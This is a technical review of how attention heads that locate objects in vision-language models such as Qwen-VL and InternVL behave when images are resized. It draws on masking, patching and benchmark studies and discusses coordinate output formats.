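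If the original image is 336 pixels wide, a head that spreads its attention evenly across the image scores 9/144, or 6.3%, before upscaling and 49/2,304, or 2.1%, afterwards. Upscaling can also reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose head A puts 40% of its image attention on the object and the rest far away, while head B puts 30% on the object and 20% on the nearby background, inside the 84-pixel region but outside the 49-pixel one. If both heads attend to the same places at both sizes, and text is excluded from the calculation, A scores 40% each time, while B scores 50% before upscaling and 30% afterwards.

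The size of this error depends on the object's position and size. If the 40-pixel object had started at pixel 10, it would have touched two tokens in each direction, and the region would have shrunk only from 56 to 49 pixels. For an object 200 pixels wide that starts at pixel 20, the region shrinks from 224 to 210 pixels. The remedy is again to sum attention over equal areas of the picture, which in the first example means 3 by 3 tokens on the small grid and 12 by 12 on the large one.

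### What happens when the heads are switched off

High region mass shows where a head looks. To find out whether the model needs the head, *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* sets its output to zero and measures accuracy again. The study scored heads on 200 RefCOCO examples and tested the masked models on the others, with these results in per cent:

| Model | No masking | 20 random heads | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
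|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |

Twenty heads are 2.6% of the total in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and 1.7% in the other two. The test was also run on seven more models, bringing the total to eleven models and eight families of language backbone. In those seven, masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy from a range of 68.8% to 93.0% to a range of 5.0% to 21.4%.

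Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost seven points with five heads masked but 76 with ten, which suggests that the remaining heads can compensate until too few are left. The masked models usually still wrote a valid box, but put it in the wrong place.

The same 20 heads also matter for questions that don't ask for a box. On Spatial457, a test with questions about objects in computer-generated scenes, masking them lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 68.2% to 36.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 78.2% to 36.9%. Across seven question-answering benchmarks and the four models in the table, masking these heads lowered scores by 9 to 41 points, while masking random heads lowered them by at most five points.

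Five to ten examples were enough to recover nearly the same top 20 heads as the full 200 examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's top 20 on RefCOCO shares 15 heads with its top 20 on RefSpatialBench, which has phrases about spatial relations, and Qwen3-VL-8B's two lists share 17. Images in these datasets probably come in many sizes, so a head that worked only within a narrow range of sizes would be unlikely to rank in both top 20s. But the study does not separate its results by size, and a head could also rank that high by scoring very well on the most common size.

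In one test, the study varied the number of visual tokens in InternVL3-8B from 256 to 3,328 to measure the time and memory needed to find heads. The largest input took 2.3 seconds per example and 16 gigabytes of memory with an efficient attention implementation. The study does not list the heads found at each input size, although running ten examples at each of several sizes would take only a few minutes at that speed.

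### Heads that two models share

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B are both built on the Qwen2.5-7B language model, but they have different vision encoders, connecting networks and training. Their published top-20 lists on RefCOCO have 15 heads in common, matched by layer and head number. Two random lists would share about half a head on average. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which are built on Qwen3-8B, share 18 of 20.

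Masking the heads confirms the match. For both pairs, masking the heads found in one model harmed the other model nearly as much as masking its own heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* gives exact figures for a third pair, built on Llama 3. Magma-8B's score fell from 68.8% to 0.0% with LLaVA-NeXT's heads masked, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell from 85.8% to 5.8% with Magma-8B's heads masked.

This is the best indirect evidence that grounding heads keep their role on different token grids. Under default settings, Qwen2.5-VL turns a 640 by 480 pixel photograph into 391 visual tokens. InternVL3 can cut a picture of that shape into twelve tiles and add a small overview, producing 3,328 tokens in a quite different order. If a head's role depended closely on the number or arrangement of visual tokens, a list of grounding heads from one model should be of little use in the other. Resizing an image seems a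 gentler change, since the encoder and all the weights stay the same.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the shared heads work equally well at 144 and 2,304 tokens. Each model's visual training could have adapted those heads to the grids that model usually sees, whereas a single model gets no such adjustment when it is given an unusually large image. The language model may simply have used these heads to retrieve words from text before it learned to use them for images, which would explain why the same head numbers appear in both models.

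A comparison within the LLaVA family comes closer to changing only the token count. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures how much attention each head gives to the image in LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 visual tokens, and LLaVA-1.6, which uses up to about 2,304. The heads of models from the same family were strongly correlated. In the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly every head gave the image more attention in version 1.6. Bi and colleagues attribute this increase partly to the larger number of image tokens.

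But LLaVA-1.6 also trained its vision encoder, which LLaVA-1.5 had kept frozen, so the two models differ in more than token count. Bi and colleagues did not analyze attention to the relevant object in LLaVA-1.6 because its tiles made the object's tokens hard to track. Their result therefore concerns heads that attend to images in general, many of which may not locate anything.

### Heads found by patching

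A different way to find heads is to ask which ones can restore a missing object. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, took 50 photographs and made a second version of each with one object painted out. They ran the model on the altered picture, copied in one head's activations from the original, and measured how far the correct answer became more likely:

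mediation fraction = (P_removed − P_patched) / (P_removed − P_original).

P is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. A fraction of 1 means the one head restores everything the model lost with the object, and 0 means it restores nothing.

Most heads scored close to 0. The few that mattered for drawing boxes were mainly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL3.5-8B. The InternVL3.5-8B range nearly matches that of the same model's visual retrieval heads, which were identified by a very different method and are in layers 17 to 24 for RefCOCO.

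Naming an object and locating it relied on mostly different heads. Of the top ten heads for each task, two were shared in the LLaVA models and one in InternVL. Removing the naming heads still harmed localization badly, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies the object and then works out its extent. If that is right, localization could fail on a small copy of a photograph because the object is too blurred to recognise, even though the heads that work out its extent still work.

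They also tested what determines the predicted box. When they copied random tokens from the object into the ring of tokens around it, the box grew to match. Shuffling the tokens inside the object made no difference to LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it cut InternVL's localization score from 72.6% to 37.7%. In LLaVA at least, the box seems to follow the outline of the tokens that carry the object's features, regardless of their order.

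An object's outermost tokens matter most. Replacing all of an object's tokens with an average vector lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 35.3% to 5.9%, but sparing a rim one token wide kept it at 31.7%. InternVL's score fell from 72.6% to 11.3% when all the tokens were replaced, but only to 72.4% when the rim was spared. Small objects lose few or no tokens when the rim is spared, which accounts for part of the difference. The rim's share of an object's tokens also changes with image size. In the running example, the rim includes all four of the object's tokens in the smallest copy, but only 28 of 64 in the largest. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count any token that overlaps the object by even one pixel, so the rim of a small object can be mostly background.

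Their most useful finding for image size is that removing the object from InternVL's overview picture lowered localization accuracy by 36.4 points, while removing it from the detailed tiles lowered accuracy by 9.7. InternVL thus gets most of its spatial information from the overview, which always measures 448 by 448 pixels. That alone might make its grounding heads look very stable across image sizes, and Qwen's models have no such overview.

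### Different heads at different words

Studies of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, have produced several lists of heads that barely overlap. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used comic strips with six panels and asked the model what happens in each panel in turn. Their score for a head is

gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ,

where Aₖₖ is the attention from the last prompt token to panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The panels had different widths, and so different numbers of tokens, but the average hides any effect of that. Gandikota and Bau kept the top 100 heads. They also ran the selection method for localization heads, and another for heads with unusually high image attention, on the same model. Among the top ten heads of each list there was almost no overlap, and only 13 heads appeared in all three top-100 lists.

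A later study, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), offers an explanation. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues showed the same model a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They traced the answer through three groups of heads. At the word "star", 16 *binding heads* in layers 15 to 21 match the word to a panel. Another 16 *relay heads*, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the panel's location to the token just before the answer, where gaze heads read the letter from the image.

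Gandikota and colleagues used activation patching to separate the steps. They copied in the binding heads' outputs from a run with a different image and a question about a different shape. In 85.9% of cases, the model then answered with the letter that its own image had at the panel position that was correct in the other run. Copying the outputs of random heads from the same layers had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases. Copying what the relay heads carry worked 87.5% of the time.

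A score that measures attention at the question will therefore tend to find binding heads, and one that measures it at the last token will tend to find gaze heads. Image size may not affect the three groups equally. Binding and gaze heads both have to pick out visual tokens, so changing the grid affects them directly. Relay heads fetch the location from a word in the question, so they should be the most stable of the three, although nobody seems to have checked.

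### How far to trust the scores

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how much such lists depend on the way researchers make them. They varied the kind of question ("What is happening in the third panel?" or "Find the truck"), the image collection (comics or COCO photographs), and the tokens whose attention they used (the last prompt token, the question tokens, or the answer tokens). The twelve combinations each gave a list of 100 heads for Qwen3-VL-8B.

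| What changed between two lists | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | 96 to 99 |
| Image collection | 84 (range 78 to 91) |
| Kind of question | 55 (range 35 to 79) |
| Tokens whose attention counts | 49 (range 36 to 79) |

Image size was not one of the factors, but the first row gives a baseline for testing it. If the lists from two image sizes shared 84 heads, the overlap would look high but would still be clearly lower than the overlap between two halves of one dataset.

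Kadir and Sonntag then tested each list in two ways. To see whether the model *needs* the heads, they blocked the heads' view of the image during four-choice questions about a photograph. They did the same with a photograph that showed none of the answers, and subtracted:

necessity = drop in the correct answer's probability with the right photograph − drop with the wrong one.

The two strongest lists, which came from "Find the truck" questions and attention at the question's own tokens, scored 0.116 and 0.126. For comparison, Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random lists with the same number of heads in each layer, and these averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. All four lists from the last prompt token scored within 0.01 of zero, including the two that use the gaze-head recipe. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002.

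The other test, steering, forces a list of heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid and compares the correct answer's probability when they attend to the right picture and to a wrong one. None of the twelve lists beat its random counterparts convincingly. Single random lists scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with one random draw, as in the original gaze-head study, is weak evidence. However, the forcing was extremely strong. In a small trial with much weaker forcing, the two lists that had done best on the necessity test scored 0.869 and 0.789, above all five random lists they were compared with. Gaze heads may still differ from random heads in a way that steering at the standard strength doesn't detect.

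Kadir and Sonntag make the same criticism of *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, which also used one random draw for each comparison. The problem matters much less here because random lists hardly varied in the necessity test, so an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain a fall from 86% to 7%. A more serious concern is that zeroing a head's output removes everything the head does, including any work on text. The masked models still produced valid boxes, though in the wrong places, which is evidence against general damage but doesn't rule it out. The claim that a few heads are necessary for locating objects therefore still holds, including for Qwen2-VL-7B, where the necessity score was smaller (0.029) but above those of all 20 random lists. However, the evidence does not uphold the broader claim that any one score identifies *the* grounding heads of a model.

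Gaze heads may have done poorly on the necessity test partly because of the task. In a four-choice question, the options are words, so the model can match them to the picture while it reads them, and the last token only has to pick a letter from the text. In the panel task of Gandikota and colleagues, the letter exists only in the image, so the last token has to retrieve it from there. Consistent with this, blocking the image at only the question and option tokens caused the full loss in the four-choice test, while blocking it at only the last token caused none. If a comparison of image sizes also changed the question format, it would be easy to confuse the effects of size and format.

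### Four meanings of "the same heads"

No published study appears to have identified grounding heads at one image size and then masked them at another. A researcher running this test would need to define stability, because at least four things could stay the same across image sizes.

| What stays the same | What to compare at two sizes | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking | The order of all heads by score | High correlation between models with the same backbone |
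| The top heads | Membership of the top 20 or top 100 | 15 and 18 of 20 shared by Qwen and InternVL models |
| The effect of masking | Accuracy lost when the same heads are off | Lists from one model disable another with the same backbone |
| The attention target | The place in the picture where the heads look | Localization heads follow the object from photograph to photograph |

The correlation over all heads could fall even if the top 20 stay the same. Fewer than 15% of heads get more than a negligible region-sum score, so the correlation mostly compares heads that barely attend to the object, and changes in their order could lower it.

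Masking similar lists of heads may not have similar effects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B keeps much of its accuracy with five heads masked but loses most of it with ten, so swapping two or three heads in a short list might determine whether accuracy drops sharply. Different lists can also have similar effects, as two versions of the region-sum score show. With five heads masked, accuracy was 56.1% using the list from prompt tokens and 79.3% using the list from answer tokens, but with ten masked it was about 10% for both.

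Masking effects are also hard to compare when the model's accuracy before masking differs between sizes. If masking the heads cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% on a large copy of a photograph and from 30% to 10% on a small one, the heads look four times as important at the large size, even though accuracy ends at 10% in both cases. The small copy may just have been too blurred for the heads to locate much.

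A head can also become less important without changing what it attends to. It might attend to the cup at both image sizes, while several other heads start attending to the cup on the larger grid. Its attention map would then look the same at both sizes, but masking it on the larger grid would no longer change the answer.

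## How answers and predicted coordinates change when an image is resized

When Wang and colleagues released Qwen2-VL, they tested whether it still answered correctly when an image changed size. They scaled the images in four benchmarks so that each gave Qwen2-VL-7B a fixed number of visual tokens, then repeated the tests with dynamic resolution.

| Visual tokens per image | InfoVQA (infographics) | RealWorldQA (spatial understanding) | OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | MMMU (college-level problems) |
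|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.9 | 56.5 | 572 | 53.3 |
| 576 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 828 | 52.8 |
| 1,600 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 824 | 52.9 |
| 3,136 | 77.3 | 70.6 | 786 | 53.4 |
| Dynamic (1,924 on average) | 75.9 | 70.1 | 866 | 53.4 |

These differences are small on MMMU but not on InfoVQA, where the score rises by 48 points, though Wang and colleagues call them small. On OCRBench, the score drops by 38 points when the token count goes from 1,600 to 3,136, even though this increase removes no detail from any image. A larger grid can therefore lower the score by itself. OCRBench contains many very small images, and Wang and colleagues suspect that enlarging them so much makes them unlike anything in the training data.

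### Upscaling and padding the same questions

Schild and de Melo tested this with 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks that include charts, mathematics and general questions about pictures. They enlarged the images by factors of 1.5 to 6, either by bicubic upscaling or by placing the unchanged picture on a white canvas. They extended the canvas in one dimension or both, with the picture in the centre or the top left corner.

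Their main measure, the area under the scaling curve (AUSC), uses only the questions that a model answered correctly at the original size:

AUSC = (1/(M − 1)) Σⱼ (Accⱼ + Accⱼ₊₁)/2,

where M is the number of enlargements, Accⱼ is the accuracy on those questions at enlargement j, and j runs from 1 to M − 1. A model that keeps every correct answer scores 1. The other measure, the prediction variance score (PVS), is the share of originally wrong answers that become right after an enlargement. The AUSC results for the Qwen models were:

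| Model | Original accuracy | Upscaling | Padding in both dimensions, centre | Both, corner | Padding in one dimension, centre | One, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 44.8% | 0.827 | 0.845 | 0.826 | 0.752 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.2% | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.6% | 0.846 | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
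| Qwen3-VL-2B | 46.6% | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.0% | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 0.683 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.842 | 0.832 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest original accuracy but was the least stable under upscaling, losing nearly a third of its correct answers on average. With padding in both dimensions, it lost only about 14%. Both operations enlarge the token grid, so the total number of tokens can't explain the difference, although the two sets of enlargements may not have covered the same range. Schild and de Melo suggest that the model has adapted too closely to a certain amount of detail per token. Upscaling also increases the distances between the picture's own tokens, and Qwen3-VL's fast rotary pairs make those distances matter more than in earlier versions. But Qwen3-VL-2B has the same arrangement of rotary pairs and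 scored 0.836, so longer distances don't always cause this instability. Neither explanation accounts for why the 8B model is less stable than the 2B model.

Every Qwen model did slightly better with the picture in the centre than in the corner. Placing the picture in the corner keeps its original division into patches as long as preprocessing doesn't rescale the canvas, so shifted patch boundaries are probably not the main reason for lost answers. Schild and de Melo attribute the difference to a learned preference for centred content.

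Overall accuracy understates how often answers change between right and wrong. Averaged over the five settings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from right to wrong on 8.6% of all questions and from wrong to right on 6.7%. These changes affected 15% of its answers but lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

The PVS results, which range from 0.29 to 0.48 for the Qwen models, are harder to trust. Schild and de Melo conclude that many errors come from how the image was divided into tokens and not from a lack of ability. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the 6.7% of questions that went from wrong to right are only 17% of those it first got wrong, while its average PVS is 0.368. By the definition above, 17% and 0.368 should be the same figure. Perhaps the published PVS counts a question as corrected if the model got it right at any one of several sizes, which would also give the model several chances to guess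 correctly.

### Why padding in one dimension does more harm

Schild and de Melo take the greater harm from padding in one dimension, which adds fewer blank tokens, as evidence against dilution. They blame unusual aspect ratios, which in their view strain the positional encoding. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model generation:

| Generation | AUSC lost by padding one dimension instead of both, centre | Corner |
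|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.064 to 0.093 | 0.097 to 0.110 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.002 to 0.012 | 0.009 to 0.011 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.019 to 0.024 | 0.018 to 0.031 |

Their argument against dilution is reasonable, but the positional explanation is doubtful for Qwen2-VL, which has the largest gap. Suppose a picture of 12 by 12 tokens sits in the top left corner of one of two canvases, either 24 tokens wide and 12 high or 24 by 24. In both cases the picture's tokens have the same rows and columns, and the question starts 24 positions after the start of the image. The rotations among the picture's tokens, and between those tokens and the question, are therefore identical on both canvases. The rotations among the picture's tokens are also identical inside Qwen2-VL's encoder, which uses only rotary positions. The square canvas contains every position that the wide one does, so if out-of-range positions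 were harming performance, they should harm it at least as much on the square canvas.

The shape of the whole image and the number and arrangement of blank tokens do differ. Qwen2-VL may have seen few very wide or very tall images in training. Qwen2.5-VL's gap almost vanishes, even though its backbone allocates rotary frequencies exactly as Qwen2-VL's does. Qwen2.5-VL has a new encoder, which the Qwen Team trained on images in their original aspect ratios. Schild and de Melo also think such training helps. Windowed attention may help too, because it keeps most of the encoder's layers from mixing blank regions into distant parts of the picture.

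The positional explanation is more plausible for Qwen3-VL, whose encoder stretches a table of learned position vectors over the whole canvas. On the wide canvas, the picture spans the table's full height but only half its width, so its horizontal and vertical spacing no longer match. However, Qwen3-VL's gap is at most 0.031.

Pixel limits can't explain the gap, because they shrink the picture more on the square canvas. With a maximum of 1,280 tokens, a 672-pixel picture keeps its size on a canvas twice as wide, which needs 1,152 tokens, but shrinks on one that is also twice as high. The shape of the finished canvas also depends on the original picture's shape. A wide photograph becomes more nearly square when padding is added below it, so sorting the results by the shape of the finished canvas would be a better test of the aspect-ratio explanation.

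Schild and de Melo also checked whether white space is harmful in itself. They took high-resolution photographs, replaced everything irrelevant to the question with white, and found that every model improved. But this also removes distracting objects, and that benefit could easily outweigh any harm from the white area.

### Shrinking an image in twelve steps

For *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 1,200 questions about images more than 1,344 pixels on each side, leaving out questions that two strong models could both answer without the image. They then shrank each image to 12 sizes, with the longer side ranging from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112, which gave 14,400 samples.

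To measure the trend, they rank the twelve sizes and the twelve accuracies and calculate Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks for size i and n is 12. A value of 1 means that accuracy rises with every step. To measure volatility, they add up the changes between neighbouring sizes, and also divide the total by the average accuracy:

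ACE = Σ |Accᵢ₊₁ − Accᵢ|, RCE = ACE / average accuracy.

ACE stands for absolute continuous error and RCE for relative continuous error. Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL process images at native resolution, while the other two models below cut them into tiles. The net rise is this report's own calculation from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy at 112 pixels | At 1,344 pixels | Net rise (points) | ACE (points) | RCE | ρ |
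|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 59.9% | 23.7 | 29.9 | 0.547 | 0.951 |
| Kimi-VL | 36.9% | 57.3% | 20.4 | 22.6 | 0.437 | 0.951 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 40.3% | 55.6% | 15.3 | 17.0 | 0.323 | 0.909 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 36.3% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0.428 | 1.000 |

Li and colleagues conclude that native-resolution models reach higher peak accuracy but are less robust, with Qwen2.5-VL the most volatile of the eight models they tested. However, ACE counts gains and losses in accuracy equally, so MiniCPM-o-2.6 has an ACE of 22.2 points even though its accuracy never fell. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's volatility is also improvement, with its net rise making up 79% of its ACE. Its accuracy fell only twice, by 2.1 points between 1,008 and 1,120 pixels (a net loss of about 25 of 1,200 questions) and by 1.0 point at the last step (about 12 questions).

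Some of InternVL's advantage at the smallest size may come from its preprocessing. Under the default limits, Qwen2.5-VL converts a 112×112-pixel image into 16 visual tokens. InternVL enlarges the same image to at least one full tile, which gives 256 tokens.

The effect of image size varies greatly with the kind of question. From 112 to 1,344 pixels, a straight line fitted to the results for all models rises by about 2 points for coarse perception, such as recognising the overall scene, but by 46 points for reading text. Results on reasoning tasks rise weakly and unevenly.

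Li and colleagues also enlarged some of the small copies again, by padding or by super-resolution, in which another model fills in plausible detail. The baseline scores match Qwen2.5-VL's. Each column compares inputs at one final size:

| Input | From 224 to 448 pixels | From 448 to 896 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Small copy, not enlarged | 44.5% | 53.2% |
| Small copy, padded | 44.8% | 55.3% |
| Small copy, super-resolution | 47.3% | 55.8% |
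| Real image at the final size | 53.2% | 59.8% |

Padding a 224-pixel copy closed almost none of the gap to the real 448-pixel image, and super-resolution closed about a third of it. Closing the rest seems to require the original detail. Padding the copies further, to 1,344 pixels, lowered the scores to 44.0% and 52.5%, slightly below the starting points. Li and colleagues suggest that a few extra visual tokens draw the model's attention to the image, while too many dilute it. But with 1,200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these small drops are weak evidence for dilution.

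They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on spatial questions with images of mixed sizes. On the related test category, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7% and RCE fell from 0.539 to 0.478, which they present as greater stability. But ACE, which is RCE multiplied by accuracy, rose from about 24 points to 29, so the model's accuracy did not vary less across image sizes.

### How slowly errors fall as tokens increase

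The widest range of token counts comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran 26 InternVL and Qwen models on high-resolution images resized to between 224 pixels and 8K. The Qwen models received from about 37 to 15,000 visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe the share of wrong answers as

L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is the size of the language backbone, R is the number of visual tokens, and the other quantities are constants fitted separately for each model series and benchmark. The floor e∞ is the error that would remain with an unlimited backbone and unlimited tokens.

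For the Qwen models, the median β was 0.17, so improvement is very slow. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples R and reduces the last term by 21%. Halving that term takes about 59 times as many tokens, and going from 37 to 15,000 tokens reduces it by 64%. The first two terms don't change with image size.

Around 31% of the pairs of question and model series had an average accuracy below 20% across all backbone and image sizes. Even in these cases, from the least computation to the most, the probability of the correct answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32% and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%.

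The exponent describes the combined effect of more tokens and more detail. Enlarging a shrunken image restores detail until the image reaches its original size, and enlarging it beyond that adds only tokens. The formula also can't represent a decline at large sizes, such as the one on OCRBench, because its last term can only fall as R grows. It is useful for deciding how large an image to give a model, but it provides little evidence about whether the model processes a large image differently.

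### From a token's position to written coordinates

When a Qwen model draws a box, it writes the corners as ordinary text, digit by digit. Finding the right visual tokens is therefore only part of the task, and the model must also have learned to convert their position into numbers. With Qwen2.5-VL's 28-pixel tokens, the left edge of column c is at

x = 28c

in pixels, or

x = 1000c / W

in normalised coordinates, where the image always counts as 1,000 units wide and W is the number of columns. The pixel rule needs only the column, while the normalised rule also needs the width of the grid. Qwen's developers have changed the format twice. For the cup in the running example, whose top left corner is two thirds of the way across and a third of the way down, the correct answers are:

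| Model | Format | 336-pixel image | 1,344-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0 to 1,000 | (667, 333) | (667, 333) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Pixels | (224, 112) | (896, 448) |
| Qwen3-VL | 0 to 1,000 | (667, 333) | (667, 333) |

The Qwen Team chose pixel coordinates for Qwen2.5-VL because it believed that relative coordinates don't represent an object's real size and position, and that pixels would let the model learn scale directly. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* argues nearly the opposite in returning to normalised coordinates, saying they make the model more robust to different resolutions and aspect ratios and are easier to use afterwards. Neither report compares the two formats in an otherwise identical model. Normalised coordinates lose precision in large images. One unit covers 3.6 pixels in an image 3,584 pixels wide.

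The coordinate format may also affect internal representations. Qwen2.5-VL's coordinates have to grow with the number of patches, which could lead it to represent position in patches. The other two models must always give position as a fraction of the image's size. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes their internal representations.

In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the position encodings of Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens and measured how far apart the predicted points were, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The average distance was about 0.16 with shuffled positions, compared with 0.40 to 0.44 with normal ones and 0.52 for random points. Without usable positions, the model apparently predicts the same few coordinates repeatedly.

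Tao and colleagues found similar clusters on large screenshots without any shuffling. In one example, the target was at (659, 857), but the unmodified model pointed at (1024, 512) and the shuffled one at (1024, 356). They conclude that position encodings degrade at high resolution. The resemblance suggests this, but the targets in their benchmark cover only 0.07% of the screen on average. A model that can't recognise such a small target might also default to the same point, even if its position encodings work perfectly.

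Cropping adds another conversion because a crop's positions restart from the top left corner, so the model has to map the enlarged region back to its place in the original image. In *ResVision* (2026), the localization error for a separate crop at double size grew from 2.3 to 6.4 tokens as the target's displacement grew from 1.4 to 18.4 tokens. The paper attributes this increase to the restarted rotary positions, but the crop also loses its surroundings, which could make it harder to match to the original.

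### A correct box in the wrong coordinates

Qwen2.5-VL never sees the original file, only the version that preprocessing has resized, so its pixel coordinates refer to that version. A researcher who forgets to convert them can mistake a correct answer for a failure to locate the object. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL locates the running example's object perfectly, with the suggested limits of 256 to 1,280 tokens:

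| Side of file | Side after preprocessing | True box in the file | Box the model writes | Overlap (IoU) without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 448 pixels | (224, 112) to (280, 168) | (299, 149) to (373, 224) | 0 |
| 672 pixels | 672 pixels | (448, 224) to (560, 336) | (448, 224) to (560, 336) | 1 |
| 1,344 pixels | 980 pixels | (896, 448) to (1120, 672) | (653, 327) to (817, 490) | 0 |

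From these scores, the model seems to locate the object only in the middle copy, and a reader might start looking for grounding heads that work at one size. Multiplying the last box by 1,344/980 brings it within a pixel of the true box. The error also looks like a spatial bias, because if the object were in the top left corner of the largest copy, the unconverted box would still have an IoU of 0.53 and pass the usual threshold of 0.5.

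*GUI-Primitives* (2026) reports that a provider shrank a screenshot without telling the caller during a run of GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark in which models point at buttons and other small targets on large screens. The model gave points such as (662, 541) for a target between (1774, 1586) and (2113, 1618), and about 1,500 of the 1,581 answers had to be converted to the original scale. The paper describes the point as consistent with an image 1,024 pixels on a side. If that were the longer side of the 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot, the conversion factor would be 3.75 and the point would still miss, while a factor of about 2.95 would put it inside the target. Guessing the factor from a few answers is therefore risky, and *GUI-Primitives* now resizes each image itself and records the factor.

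Some models don't always give coordinates in the same format. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) asked Gemini 4 for pixel coordinates on 94 whole images. Fourteen of the answers contained numbers above 1,000, which could only be pixels, while most of the others were normalised. *CutVerse* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL can use either format depending on the prompt, and converts the model's normalised answers to pixels by multiplying by the screen width and dividing by 999.

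Scoring the same answers in both formats is a quick way to check for this mistake. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) did this for the newer Qwen3.5 models on 9,630 questions about medical images. For the 4B model in its reasoning mode, the average IoU was 4.52% when the answers were read as pixels and 4.55% when they were read as normalised coordinates. Both scores are low, so the model failed to locate the objects, unless its answers were in a third format.

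### Giving the model a ruler

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make it easier for a model to convert positions into pixel coordinates. They placed text tokens, called RULER tokens, before the visual tokens. Each one contains a pixel coordinate and has the same position number as the matching row and column of the image. One set works for both axes because visual tokens are square. By default there is one RULER token for every eight visual tokens along an axis, so in Qwen2.5-VL they contain the coordinates 0, 224, 448 and so on.

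To compute the left edge of column 35, the model can find the mark at column 32, copy its value of 896, and add the width of three 28-pixel tokens to get 980. The amount added never exceeds 224 pixels, however large the image is, so the model doesn't have to learn a new mapping for each resolution. This relies on language models' ability to find and copy an earlier token. A 1,344-pixel image needs only seven marks alongside its 2,304 visual tokens.

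They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on web pages and tested it on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screens are larger than those in the training data. The model scored 34.6% without RULER tokens and 37.2% with them, a gain of 2.6 points, or about 41 more targets. The paper's introduction gives the starting score as 31.1%, but that score belongs to UGround-V1-7B, a different model trained on the same dataset. In a model they trained from scratch, RULER tokens added 2.7 points. On two benchmarks with lower-resolution screens, Qwen2.5-VL gained only 0.9 and 0.8 points.

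RULER tokens probably help, but perhaps not in the way their inventors describe. Qwen2.5-VL's fastest width pair turns by only 0.0014 radians over eight columns, so its rotations barely differ between adjacent marks on the horizontal axis. Changing the spacing of the marks also had no consistent effect, although closer marks should leave the model a smaller offset to add. The largest mark indicates the image's size, which alone might help the model choose coordinates in the right range. Comparing horizontal with vertical errors would help separate these explanations, but the published scores record only whether a point falls inside its target.

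### What answers reveal about mechanism

Equal accuracy at two image sizes is weak evidence that a model works the same way at both. Liu, Zhang and colleagues retrained models without rotary positions between visual tokens. These models did about as well at the usual overlap threshold as those trained with the positions, though the two versions must have obtained their spatial information differently. A single model could similarly switch sources of spatial information as its grid grows, for example from the encoder's order signal to the backbone's backup, and still give the same answers. Accuracy can also stay level while the model gets different questions right, as happened with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

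Lower accuracy on a small copy is just as ambiguous. If the lettering on a sign has blurred, the model will answer a question about it incorrectly even when every head attends to the right place and every layer works as usual. This loss of detail could explain most of the changes in *Res-Bench*.

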